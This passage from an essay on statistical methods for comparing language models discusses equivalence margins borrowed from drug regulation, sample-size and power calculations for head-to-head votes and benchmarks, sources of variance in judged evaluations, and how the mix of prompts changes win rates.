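The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, a 95% interval, which limits false claims of equivalence to 2.5%. With Alpaca's 95% interval, 43% to 58%, the verdicts on both margins stay the same.

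### Choosing the margin

Since Alpaca passes at 10 points and fails at 5, the parity claim depends on the choice of margin. A tester who has already seen the interval could pick 7 points and declare success. Regulators therefore want the margin in writing before the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not accept a finding of non-inferiority if the sponsor chose the margin after the trial failed to show superiority, according to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The EMA also objects to margins chosen because the planned trial can meet them. If no feasible trial could rule out an important difference, the sponsor should admit that.

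The best starting point is what the difference between the models would mean in use. Suppose a company sends 1,000 letters a week and considers switching to a cheaper model with a 45% win rate against its current one. Readers would prefer the current model's letter 550 times and the new model's 450 times, a net loss of 100 letters a week. The company can decide whether that loss is tolerable, and would probably decide differently if the letters contained medical advice. It should also read some of the losing letters, because a win rate does not measure how much worse they are.

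Regulators disagree about whether other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one for a drug with fewer serious side effects. EMA does not let sponsors argue at the planning stage from advantages they only assume, and prefers that they demonstrate those advantages separately. EMA's approach suits published claims about language models better, because "slightly worse at a tenth of the price" is more informative than "equal" with a margin that the developer has widened, without saying so, because the model is cheap.

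A known difference between models can also set an upper limit on how large a gap still counts as parity. The FDA sets such a limit from the established drug's advantage over a placebo. In earlier trials, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase had reduced deaths after heart attacks by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1. The FDA used the more cautious 2.1 and required a new drug, reteplase, to keep at least half of that benefit. The trial therefore had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

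In comparisons of language models, an older or weaker model can take the place of a placebo. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ALPAGASUS*, retrained Alpaca on the best 9,000 of its 52,000 examples. Three people then compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and the new model won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times. Without the ties, its win rate is 66%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 75%. A cautious estimate of the improvement uses the low end of that interval, which is 6 points above an even split. If a later model claimed parity with AlpaGasus and had to keep half of that improvement, the margin would be 3 points. Counting ties as half a win lowers the cautious estimate to less than 4 points, so anyone setting a margin has to say how ties are counted. A 10-point margin would be too wide either way, because a model no better than the original Alpaca might pass.

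The differences among leading models are even smaller. The top fifteen models in Arena's November 2026 ratings would all count as equal with a margin of 5 points.

Disagreement between judges is a weaker basis for a margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment by Yagubyan that repeated each pairwise judgment fifty times. The preferred answer changed in 13.6% of trials on average. Random reversals between two equal models go both ways and cancel out over many prompts, so that figure does not justify a margin of 13.6 points. A more relevant figure is the difference between the win rates that two panels report for the same pair of models. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers and simulated judges differed by 1.5 points on Alpaca, and with a margin narrower than that, the result would depend on which panel was used.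 Disagreement can show that a margin is too narrow, but it should not be used to justify a wide one, because testers with the least reliable judges would then find parity easiest to claim.

Kaplan's own study compared a 7-billion-parameter model with cheaper-to-run versions of itself on 220 prompts. A language model judge scored every answer from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points before the run. A version that stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 passed. A 3-bit version failed, losing 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. Kaplan gives two reasons for the margin. The judge had flagged no effect that small as noticeable in pilot tests, and 0.3 was the resolution of those tests. The first reason is relevant, though a person might notice smaller effects than the judge did. The second is the kind EMA rejects, because it concerns what the test can detect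 rather than what users can tolerate.

### Careless tests and gradual decline

Careless testing usually makes a real difference harder to detect, which helps a tester who wants to show equality. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* warns that many flaws in a trial push the result towards equivalence, and the FDA gives the same warning about non-inferiority trials. In head-to-head comparisons, inattentive judges have this effect. If model A's true win rate is 42% and half of the verdicts are random, the observed rate will approach 46%. A large enough test would then wrongly conclude that A's win rate is within 5 points of 50%, when the true gap is 8 points.

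A tester can guard against this by showing that the test would have detected a difference. Regulators call this property assay sensitivity. The FDA notes that two drugs can perform alike because both work or because neither does, and EMA considers a trial with a third group on placebo the best design where ethics permit it. Testers of language models can add a third model known to be weaker. Kaplan included two versions with losses measured in earlier runs. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, although the losses were about twice as large as predicted, so its failure to find a loss in the 4-bit version is some evidence of parity. The Alpaca team had no such check, which would have been useful because their prompts separated models poorly.

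Even sound non-inferiority tests can hide a decline if each new model faces only its predecessor. Drug researchers call this biocreep. If one drug keeps half of the standard treatment's benefit and its successor keeps half of what remains, patients receive a quarter of the original benefit. Suppose a developer releases five updates to a language model, each with a true win rate of 46% against the version before. Given enough votes, every update would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the odds multiply:

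(0.46/0.54)⁵ ≈ 0.45

Odds of 0.45 correspond to a win rate of 31% for the fifth update against the original. The developer also has to compare each update with a fixed reference to notice the decline. If the original model is no longer running, its stored answers to a fixed set of prompts can serve as that reference.

### Percentages of a rival's quality

Vicuna's "90%" and Guanaco's "99.3%" of ChatGPT's quality were not the only claims of this type. Chen and colleagues reported that AlpaGasus-13B had 90.1% of the "capacity" of text-davinci-003, 81.2% of Claude's and 78.4% of ChatGPT's, with GPT-4 scoring answers from 1 to 10. An example shows why such ratios do not translate into win rates. Suppose a rival scores 9 on each of ten prompts, and two other models score as follows:

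| | Scores on ten prompts | Average | Share of the rival's average | Win rate against the rival, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 8 on nine prompts, 9 on one | 8.1 | 90% | 5% |
| Model D | 10 on seven prompts, 4 on two, 3 on one | 8.1 | 90% | 70% |

Suppose two models each have "90% of the rival's quality". Model C does slightly worse than the rival on almost every prompt, while Model D usually does better but fails badly on three prompts. Neither is near parity with the rival in a head-to-head comparison.

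The percentage also depends on how the judge labels the scale. If the same judge scored from 11 to 20 instead of 1 to 10, every score would rise by 10, and both models would have 18.1/19, or 95%, of the rival's quality with the same answers. Ratios make sense for quantities with a true zero. The FDA uses them for death rates, where zero means that nobody died, but a score of zero on a quality scale has no comparable meaning. Average scores can still support a parity claim if the tester uses the difference between them, as Kaplan did, and sets a margin for that difference in advance.

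### Exploratory releases

Developers can reply that this is too much to ask of an early release. Drug regulators set margins because patients may die if a new treatment is worse, and researchers check how well trials report them. *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* (Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues, 2012), for instance, compared published trials with the CONSORT extension, a reporting checklist for such trials. A university group with a model that cost a few hundred dollars has much less at stake. Taori and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary, put a demonstration online so that readers could test Alpaca, and planned a more rigorous evaluation. If they had waited for a formal equivalence test, other researchers would have had the model later and gained little.

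This is a good argument for publishing a small test without a margin, but not for concluding from it that two models have "very similar performance". Readers repeat that claim about the models without the word "preliminary". The team could have described the result just as briefly: "In 179 blind comparisons, our judges preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be from 43% to 58%."

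A tester who has not set a margin can also report the smallest margin that the result would have met. Kaplan (2026) calls this the "equivalence bound" in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and acknowledges that the study's reference value of 5 points was not fixed in advance. Alpaca's bound is 6.4 points, which may reassure a reader who can tolerate a difference of 10 points, but a reader who can tolerate only 3 will want more data.

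A developer can write "equal to within 5 points on these prompts" only if the tester chose the 5-point margin beforehand and the whole interval lies within it. If only the lower end of the interval is within the margin, the developer can write "not worse by more than 5 points". "On a par" would claim too much, since the FDA notes that even a successful non-inferiority trial rarely shows that two drugs are equivalent or similar. If the whole interval is within the margin but below 50%, the accurate description is "slightly worse, by less than 5 points".

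## How many comparisons are needed

Once a developer has settled on a claim and a margin, the number of votes needed depends mainly on the size of the difference that matters. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many votes.

### Detecting a difference

In the simplest case, the votes are independent, none are ties, and each comes from a different prompt. If the two models are equally good, the observed win rate after n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The tester calls a difference significant when the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

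Suppose that the true win rate sits exactly on this threshold. The observed rate then lands beyond the threshold half of the time and short of it the other half, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true win rate has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors from 50%, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true value only 20% of the time. The preference margin δ must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

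δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/(4δ²) ≈ 1.96/δ²

The last 1.96 is 2.80²/4 and matches the significance threshold only by coincidence. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, giving n ≈ 2.63/δ², the formula Lee recommends for planning.

| True win rate | Preference margin δ | Untied votes for 80% power | Untied votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
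| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |

These figures are approximate because the formula treats the number of wins as continuous. An exact test at 196 votes has about 77% power, not 80%. The approximation gets worse with smaller samples, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against relying on it for fewer than a few hundred items.

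Ties increase the number of comparisons a tester has to run. In Lee's Arena data, judges declared a tie in about 21% of comparisons between closely matched models, compared with 11% for pairs in general. At a tie rate of 21%, collecting 785 untied votes takes about 1,000 comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win does not reduce this number. If a share t of comparisons are ties, the margin shrinks from δ to (1 − t)δ and the variance of each result shrinks from 1/4 to about (1 − t)/4, so the tester still needs 1.96/((1 − t)δ²) comparisons.

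Power calculations are much older than language models, but researchers in language processing seldom used them. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) gave the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of people prefer one to the other. A study of 100 people would detect that preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. They concluded that most human evaluations in the field had too few raters or too few items to detect small differences.

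### Showing equality

An equivalence test needs slightly more votes than a test for a difference of the same size, because the result has to clear both ends of the margin. Suppose that the models really are equal and the tester uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The observed win rate has to fall at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. For this to happen 80% of the time, each limit must lie 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors from 50%, so for an equivalence margin m

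n = (1.645 + 1.28)²/(4m²) ≈ 2.14/m²

| Equivalence margin | Untied votes for 80% power, if the models are equal | Fewest votes with which the test can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5,353 | 1,691 |
| 5 points | 857 | 271 |
| 10 points | 215 | 68 |

The last column gives the sample size below which even an even split fails the test, because the 90% interval extends beyond the margin. The Alpaca team's 179 untied comparisons were too few to support a claim of equality within 5 points, however the wins were split. With a 10-point margin, the same test had about a 70% chance of supporting the claim if the models were equal.

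Equality is also the most favourable assumption. If model A's true win rate is 48%, it is still equivalent to B within 5 points, but it is only 3 points from the lower limit, so the test needs about 1,700 votes instead of 857. A developer who expects a small deficit should plan for the larger number. Under the stricter standard that EMA proposes, with a 95% interval, two equal models need 1,051 votes instead of 857. Showing non-inferiority takes fewer votes because only the lower limit matters. Two equal models need about 620 votes with a 5-point margin and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

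### What a finished test could have detected

A tester with a fixed budget can turn the formula around. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size finds with a stated power. For untied votes and 80% power it is

δ = 1.40/√n

Applied to some of the comparisons from 2023, the formula gives the following limits.

| Comparison | Untied votes | Smallest true win rate detectable with 80% power |
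|---|---|---|
| Claude against GPT-4 on Arena | 66 | 67% |
| Alpaca against text-davinci-003, student judges | 179 | 60.5% |
| Mistral Medium against GPT-4 on Arena | 566 | 56% |
| OpenAssistant against GPT-3.5-turbo | 5,889 | 52%, if the votes had been independent |

A power calculation helps show how much of a failed parity claim is due to sample size. If Alpaca's later win rate of 40.7% had been the true rate on the students' prompts with the students as judges, their 179 comparisons would have had about a 70% chance of finding a significant difference.

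The minimum detectable effect depends only on the design, so a tester can calculate it before collecting any votes. Some researchers instead calculate power after the test, from the observed difference. Card and colleagues advise against this, since power calculated this way is always low when the result is non-significant, and so it adds nothing to the p-value. They recommend computing power for a range of plausible differences.

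Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 untied votes to estimate the margin. But with 50 votes and a true win rate of 55%, the observed rate will often fall between 48% and 62%, and the sample sizes calculated from those two rates differ by a factor of 36. Planning for the smallest difference that would matter to users is safer because it doesn't require an estimate of the true difference.

### How often a null result hides a real difference

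The question sets behind the Vicuna and Guanaco claims had 80 questions. Suppose a developer collects 80 untied votes, one per question, and the better model's true win rate is 60%. For an exact two-sided test to detect a difference at the 5% level, one model has to win at least 50 votes. The better model does so only about 37% of the time, so the test would usually miss the difference.

The share of non-significant results that miss a real difference also depends on how common real differences are. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs of models are equal, half have a true win rate of 60%, and each pair gets a test with 80 votes. About 483 of the 500 equal pairs will produce a non-significant result, and 17 will produce a false positive. About 316 of the 500 unequal pairs will also produce a non-significant result. A developer who announced parity after each of these 799 non-significant results would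 be wrong about two times in five.

Nobody knows the true mix of equal and unequal pairs, so the table varies the assumptions.

| Share of pairs that are unequal | True win rate in those pairs | Votes per test | Differences missed | Non-significant results that hide a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80 | 63% | 39% |
| 25% | 60% | 80 | 63% | 18% |
| 75% | 60% | 80 | 63% | 66% |
| 50% | 55% | 80 | 89% | 48% |
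| 50% | 70% | 80 | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 60% | 200 | 21% | 18% |

If the true split in unequal pairs is 55 to 45, a non-significant result from 80 votes is almost worthless as evidence, because it lowers the chance that a given pair is unequal only from 50% to 48%. If the true split is 70 to 30, the same result is good evidence against a gap of that size.

Dividing pairs into "equal" and "60 to 40" is a simplification, since two models with different training are probably never exactly equal and real margins spread over a continuous range. The calculation also assumes independent votes. If votes are dependent, a tester who ignores this will report more false positives, and one who allows for it will miss more differences.

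Small tests also exaggerate the significant differences they find. If the better model's true win rate is 60%, it still has to win at least 62.5% of 80 votes to reach significance, so every significant result in its favor overstates its win rate. Card and colleagues describe this exaggeration as a general consequence of low power. A developer who runs several small tests and publishes only the significant wins will therefore report leads that shrink in larger tests.

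### How large real differences are

Lee measured the margins between models in two collections of human votes published in 2023, one from Arena and one from MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts chosen by researchers. Lee then calculated how many votes are needed to detect each margin with 90% power, using the 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 untied votes and 15 pairs from MT-Bench.

| Position in the ranking of pairs by margin | Arena: margin | Arena: votes needed | MT-Bench: margin | MT-Bench: votes needed |
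|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest tenth ends at | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| Smallest quarter ends at | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |

Half of the Arena pairs had a win rate above 82%, and a few dozen votes would settle such a comparison. The six pairs (17.6%) with a margin of 0.10 or less were the difficult cases. Because the sample had only 34 pairs, the share of such close pairs in a larger collection could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%.

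According to the paper's introduction, margins of 0.10 or less require at least 500 judgments for 90% power. But the paper's formula gives 2.63/0.10² = 263 for a margin of exactly 0.10. About 500 judgments are needed at 0.072, the median margin among the six close pairs, since 2.63/0.072² ≈ 507. So about half of these pairs need more than 500 judgments, and the rest need between 263 and 500.

Differences between code-writing models were smaller. In BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs, 27 of 66 pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those 27 was 0.049, which would take about 1,100 votes to detect by the same formula. But Lee included pairs with as few as ten untied votes, for which the margin has a standard error of about 0.16, so the share of close pairs is a rough estimate.

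Today's leading models are much closer in strength than most of these pairs. In Arena's November 2026 ratings, the first model has an expected win rate of 54.9% against the fifteenth, a difference that takes about 825 untied votes to detect with 80% power. Its expected win rate against the second model is 51.0%, which would take about 19,300 untied votes to detect. Arena can use fewer direct votes between two models because its ratings also draw on votes against other models, but a developer with only two models and one panel of judges doesn't have that extra data.

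### Whether a clever allocation of votes helps

If some kinds of prompt reveal the difference between two models better than others, a tester might save votes by concentrating on them. Lee proved that, in the worst case, no allocation of votes beats one proportional to each prompt type's fixed share of real use by more than a constant factor. For example, a tester who gives coding prompts half the votes their share warrants collects half as much evidence about them. If the models differ only on coding, this test is weaker than a proportional one.

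The result guards against bad luck, but a tester who knows which types of prompt separate the models can do better. Lee tried a scheme that first spends a few votes on every type, then concentrates on the types that seem to separate the models most. In replays of existing Arena votes, the scheme did not raise average power and sometimes lowered it. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with a gain of 17.5 points for one pair and none for most. The tests were far too weak with or without the scheme. Concentrating votes also means that the win rate no longer describes the original mixture of prompts.

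Lee argues that a fixed set such as MT-Bench is more efficient because its prompts give more consistent results. The measured variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Arena as on MT-Bench. However, more than 99.9% of the Arena prompts had only one vote for a given pair, so the Arena figure also includes disagreement between voters. The margins in the table above are also slightly smaller for MT-Bench than for Arena, although a resampling check with equal numbers of votes favoured MT-Bench. The data therefore don't establish how much efficiency a curated set of prompts gains.

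### Tests with right answers

On a benchmark with an answer key, the outcome is a gap in accuracy, d. If both models answer the same questions, each question gives a difference of 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. Let σ_D² be the variance of these differences. The number of questions needed for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_D²/d² ≈ 7.85 × σ_D²/d²

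and the minimum detectable gap is 2.80 × σ_D/√n. For closely matched models, σ_D² is almost equal to the share of questions on which exactly one model is right.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two small models on HellaSwag, a test with 10,042 questions. Gemma-7B alone was right on 295 questions and Llama-3-8B alone on 249. Those 544 questions are 5.4% of the test, and the gap in accuracy is 0.46 percentage points. Detecting this gap takes 7.85 × 0.054/0.0046², or about 20,000 questions, about twice as many as HellaSwag has. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, each model would need about 109,000 questions.

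The paired formula is equivalent to the vote formula. The 544 questions that only one model got right are like untied votes, of which Gemma won 54.2%, and the other 95% of the questions are ties. Detecting a 54.2% win rate takes about 1,100 untied votes. Since only 5.4% of the questions are untied, that again requires roughly 20,000 questions. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues call the standard test for comparing two systems on the same items, uses only the untied questions.

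A tester who does not yet know σ_D² can start from a rule of thumb. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. For models near 50% accuracy, the rule gives 1.96/d² questions, or about 785 for a gap of 5 points. The rule can be far off for individual pairs. For the two HellaSwag models, which had a correlation of 0.81, it would have overstated the number of questions needed by a factor of nearly three.

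Card and colleagues applied the same reasoning in 2020 to GLUE, then a popular set of language tests. On MRPC, which has 1,725 items, a new system had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for the difference to be detectable with 80% power. Papers that claimed improvements on MRPC reported an average gain of 0.6 points. On WNLI, which has 147 items, the smallest detectable gain was 5.3 points and the average reported gain was 1.7. Larger GLUE tests, such as MNLI, could detect typical gains.

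### Rankings that the data do not support

Kotawala checked two public leaderboards for "unresolved" rankings, those where the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Among five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared in pairs on four benchmarks, 11 of 40 rankings were unresolved. These were all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved.

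An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. A gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors but resolved only at 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro differ by 0.86 points with a p-value of 0.008, so most researchers would call the difference significant, but Kotawala counts it as unresolved. The other three unresolved gaps between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro are not significant. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such analyses, reports a similar result from another public comparison, in which a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

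The MMLU-Pro count rises from 4 to 6 when Kotawala allows for similarity among questions on the same subject. The standard correction multiplies the required number of questions by

design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × ICC

where the ICC, or intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the differences within a subject are. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each, so even a small correlation has a large effect. The fourth model leads the fifth by 6.6 points, and 433 independent questions would be enough to detect such a gap. But the lead comes mostly from particular subjects. The ICC is 0.036, the design effect is 31.5, and the requirement rises to about 13,600 questions.

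This correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range that the test could have covered. If the claim concerns only these 14, in these proportions, the subjects are not a random sample and the original count of 4 is the relevant one. The count also depends on the choice of clusters. Splitting each subject in half gave 5 unresolved rankings, and grouping questions by difficulty gave 9.

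Kotawala also describes an error that halves the required sample size. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their scores. The correct number of questions is 1,028. A tester who has only a calculator for unpaired data might multiply its output by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing. If the calculator uses the variance of only one model's score, it returns 736, and the adjusted result is 515. The variance of a difference includes the variances of both scores, so the calculator should return about 1,471, which the adjustment reduces to roughly the correct number. Kotawala lists G*Power and the R package pwr among the tools that return 736. The standard formula for two independent groups gives 1,471 per group, so it is worth entering this example first to see which figure such a tool returns.

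### New prompts or more votes

The formulas for votes assume one vote per prompt. Many testers have a limited set of prompts and collect several votes on each, or have each model answer each prompt several times. Whether this helps depends on where the variation comes from.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic split for a single model's score. Part of the variance comes from the choice of questions, because some are harder than others, and part from the model's answers, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging K answers to each question divides only the answer variance by K. If difficulty is spread evenly, so that the chance of a right answer ranges uniformly from 0 to 1, the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6. Relative to a single answer per question, the total variance becomes

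(1 + 2/K)/3

Sampling two answers per question instead of one removes a third of the variance, and sampling four removes half. Sampling more answers can't remove more than two-thirds, because the variation between questions remains.

A head-to-head comparison has a further source of variation, the judgment. Let σ_P² be the variance in the win rate between prompts, σ_A² the variance between different pairs of answers to the same prompt, and σ_J² the variance between votes on the same pair of answers. With n prompts, K pairs of answers per prompt and R votes on each pair, the variance of the observed win rate is

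σ_P²/n + σ_A²/(nK) + σ_J²/(nKR)

For closely matched models, the three variances add up to about 1/4, the variance of a single untied vote. With one vote per prompt, the variance of the average over n votes is therefore about 1/(4n), regardless of how much each source contributes, so the simple formula 1.96/δ² works without knowing the individual variances. Their relative sizes matter when prompts are repeated. The following table compares four ways to allocate 1,000 votes, assuming variances of 0.05 for prompts, 0.05 for answers and 0.15 for votes.

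| Design | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent votes | Detectable margin at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one vote each | 1.6 points | 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 200 prompts, five new pairs of answers each, one vote per pair | 2.1 points | 556 | 5.9 points |
| 200 prompts, five votes on the same pair of answers | 2.5 points | 385 | 7.1 points |
| 100 prompts, ten votes on the same pair of answers | 3.4 points | 217 | 9.5 points |

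If only the number of votes is limited, a vote on a new prompt is always at least as good as another vote on old answers, because it averages out all three kinds of variation. A vote on new answers to an old prompt falls in between. A tester who treats the 1,000 votes on 100 prompts as independent will report a standard error less than half the true one. OpenAssistant's 5,889 votes had this weakness.

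Repeated votes become worthwhile when a prompt is expensive, for instance because a specialist has to write it. If a new prompt with its answers costs c times as much as a vote, the most economical number of votes per prompt is about

R = √(c × σ_J²/(σ_P² + σ_A²))

With the variances assumed above and a prompt that costs as much as six votes, three votes per prompt is best. The tester reaches a given precision for 23% less money than with one vote per prompt. If a prompt costs the same as a vote, one vote per prompt is best.

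The same logic explains when repeated answers help on benchmarks. Wang found that in paired comparisons, repeated answers usually add more variation than questions do, because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times these significance thresholds. Wang's data all come from tests with right answers, so the same proportions may not hold for preferences.

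Some testers try to remove the variation in answers by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this unless users will run the model at that setting. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature makes a model always right on questions it had answered correctly 70% of the time and always wrong on those it had answered correctly 40% of the time. This removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variation between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeating the questions cannot reduce.

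Giving both models the same random numbers is a more promising idea for benchmarks. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method needed up to 40% fewer samples on some subjects of the MMLU benchmark, and it leaves the expected difference in accuracy unchanged. In head-to-head comparisons, however, it can change the true win rates, and even the ranking of three or more models, no matter how many samples the tester collects. A tester who used it to collect fewer votes would not be measuring what users experience when they query the models separately.

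### Errors that more prompts do not reduce

If a language model is the judge, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also affect the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for both to the variance. Averaging over several judges or wordings reduces these terms, but adding prompts does not. Suppose the win rates reported by different but equally suitable judges have a standard deviation of 3 points. With one judge, the standard error for a claim about such judges in general can't fall below 3 points, however many comparisons are made. With three judges, the minimum is about 1.7 points.

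Messing demonstrated the effect on 4,676 Arena matches, which three language models each judged with five wordings of the instructions. He treated the average over all fifteen combinations of model and wording as the truth. A 95% interval computed from a single combination should contain that average 95% of the time, but with 2,000 matches it did so only 78% of the time. More data made the coverage worse, because the interval narrowed around one judge's result. In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

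These corrections matter for the claim that one model's answers are better, because that claim should not depend on the choice of judge. The ordinary standard error is enough for the narrower claim that one named judge, with fixed instructions, prefers model A.

The best use of extra money differs between tests. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions helped most. Kaplan, who measured how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, found that most of the noise came from the model's own answers and that adding questions would improve precision more than improving the judge would.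 Because each question appeared in six paraphrases, Kaplan counted the 180 prompts in a set as 30 independent questions.

Repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks can also make results look more precise than they are. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, publishes intervals that reflect only how much scores vary when the same models repeat the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and the software that connects the model to the computer, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs, although two models with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly.

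A small pilot can show which source of variation is largest before the tester spends the main budget. Messing recommends having several judges assess the same small set of items under several wordings, then estimating each variance and calculating whether more items, judges or wordings would reduce the standard error most. A similar pilot with human judges would use a few dozen prompts, with two pairs of answers per prompt and at least two votes on each pair. Without the repeated votes, a tester can't separate disagreement between judges from differences between prompts.

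## Choosing the prompts

Adding prompts makes a win rate more precise, but the win rate still describes only the population the tester sampled. A developer who tests two models on 5,000 requests from lawyers learns which model answers lawyers' requests better, but very little about how the models compare on requests from schoolchildren.

### Defining the intended use

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its guide *Best Practice* to begin with the purpose of a test, then define what they want to measure and acknowledge what they leave out. The guide is mainly about automated tests of capability, but the same order suits head-to-head comparisons.

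If a company wants a model to draft letters, its target population might be all the letters its staff will request next year. It cannot sample those requests yet, so it draws from the closest available list, such as last year's requests. The two can differ if, for example, staff stopped requesting legal letters because the old model wrote them poorly. A test on last year's requests would then contain too few legal letters.

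Testers should pick prompts from the list at random. People who pick by hand tend to choose the interesting requests and skip the dull ones that make up most of the work. If a few heavy users wrote most of the requests, limiting the number of prompts per user keeps their habits from dominating the sample.

The need to judge answers quickly also distorts the choice of prompts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks have to run quickly and regularly, so their designers choose clean tasks with a clear end, while much real work is messy. Its example is GDPval, a costly OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it, yet the effects of AI on the economy remained muted. Slow adoption could also explain the muted effects, so the example is suggestive at most. The International Network similarly notes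 that automatic grading favours tasks a machine can score. The judges' skills also limit the choice of prompts, which is why the Berkeley preference result for imitation models does not cover programming.

### The mix of categories

Most populations of prompts contain several kinds of task, and a model may be better at one and worse at another. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons with model B on letters and 42% on code. An office and a software company each test the two models on 1,000 prompts, mixed in proportion to their own use.

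| Category | A's win rate | Office: prompts | Office: wins for A | Software company: prompts | Software company: wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 60% | 800 | 480 | 200 | 120 |
| Code | 42% | 200 | 84 | 800 | 336 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 564 | 1,000 | 456 |

A wins 56.4% of the comparisons at the office and 45.6% at the software company, although neither model has changed any answer. The overall win rate is the average of the category win rates, each weighted by its share of the prompts:

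p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

With these figures, the winner changes when letters make up 44% of the prompts. A tester who happened to use that mix would find a win rate of 50%, and a larger sample would only confirm it. The models would be equal on that mix, but the overall win rate would hide A's 10-point advantage on letters and B's 8-point advantage on code.

A tester can control the mix by dividing the list into categories and drawing at random from each one (stratified sampling). The numbers drawn need not match the shares in real use, because the tester can weight the results to match those shares afterwards. If the office draws 800 letters and 200 pieces of code, the standard error is 1.6 points for the overall win rate and 3.5 points for code alone. Drawing 500 of each and weighting the results 80 to 20 raises the overall standard error to only 1.8 points and cuts the standard error for code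 to 2.2. The even split is better if the office intends to report the categories separately.

Real models change rank in the same way. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reported an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A software company choosing by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

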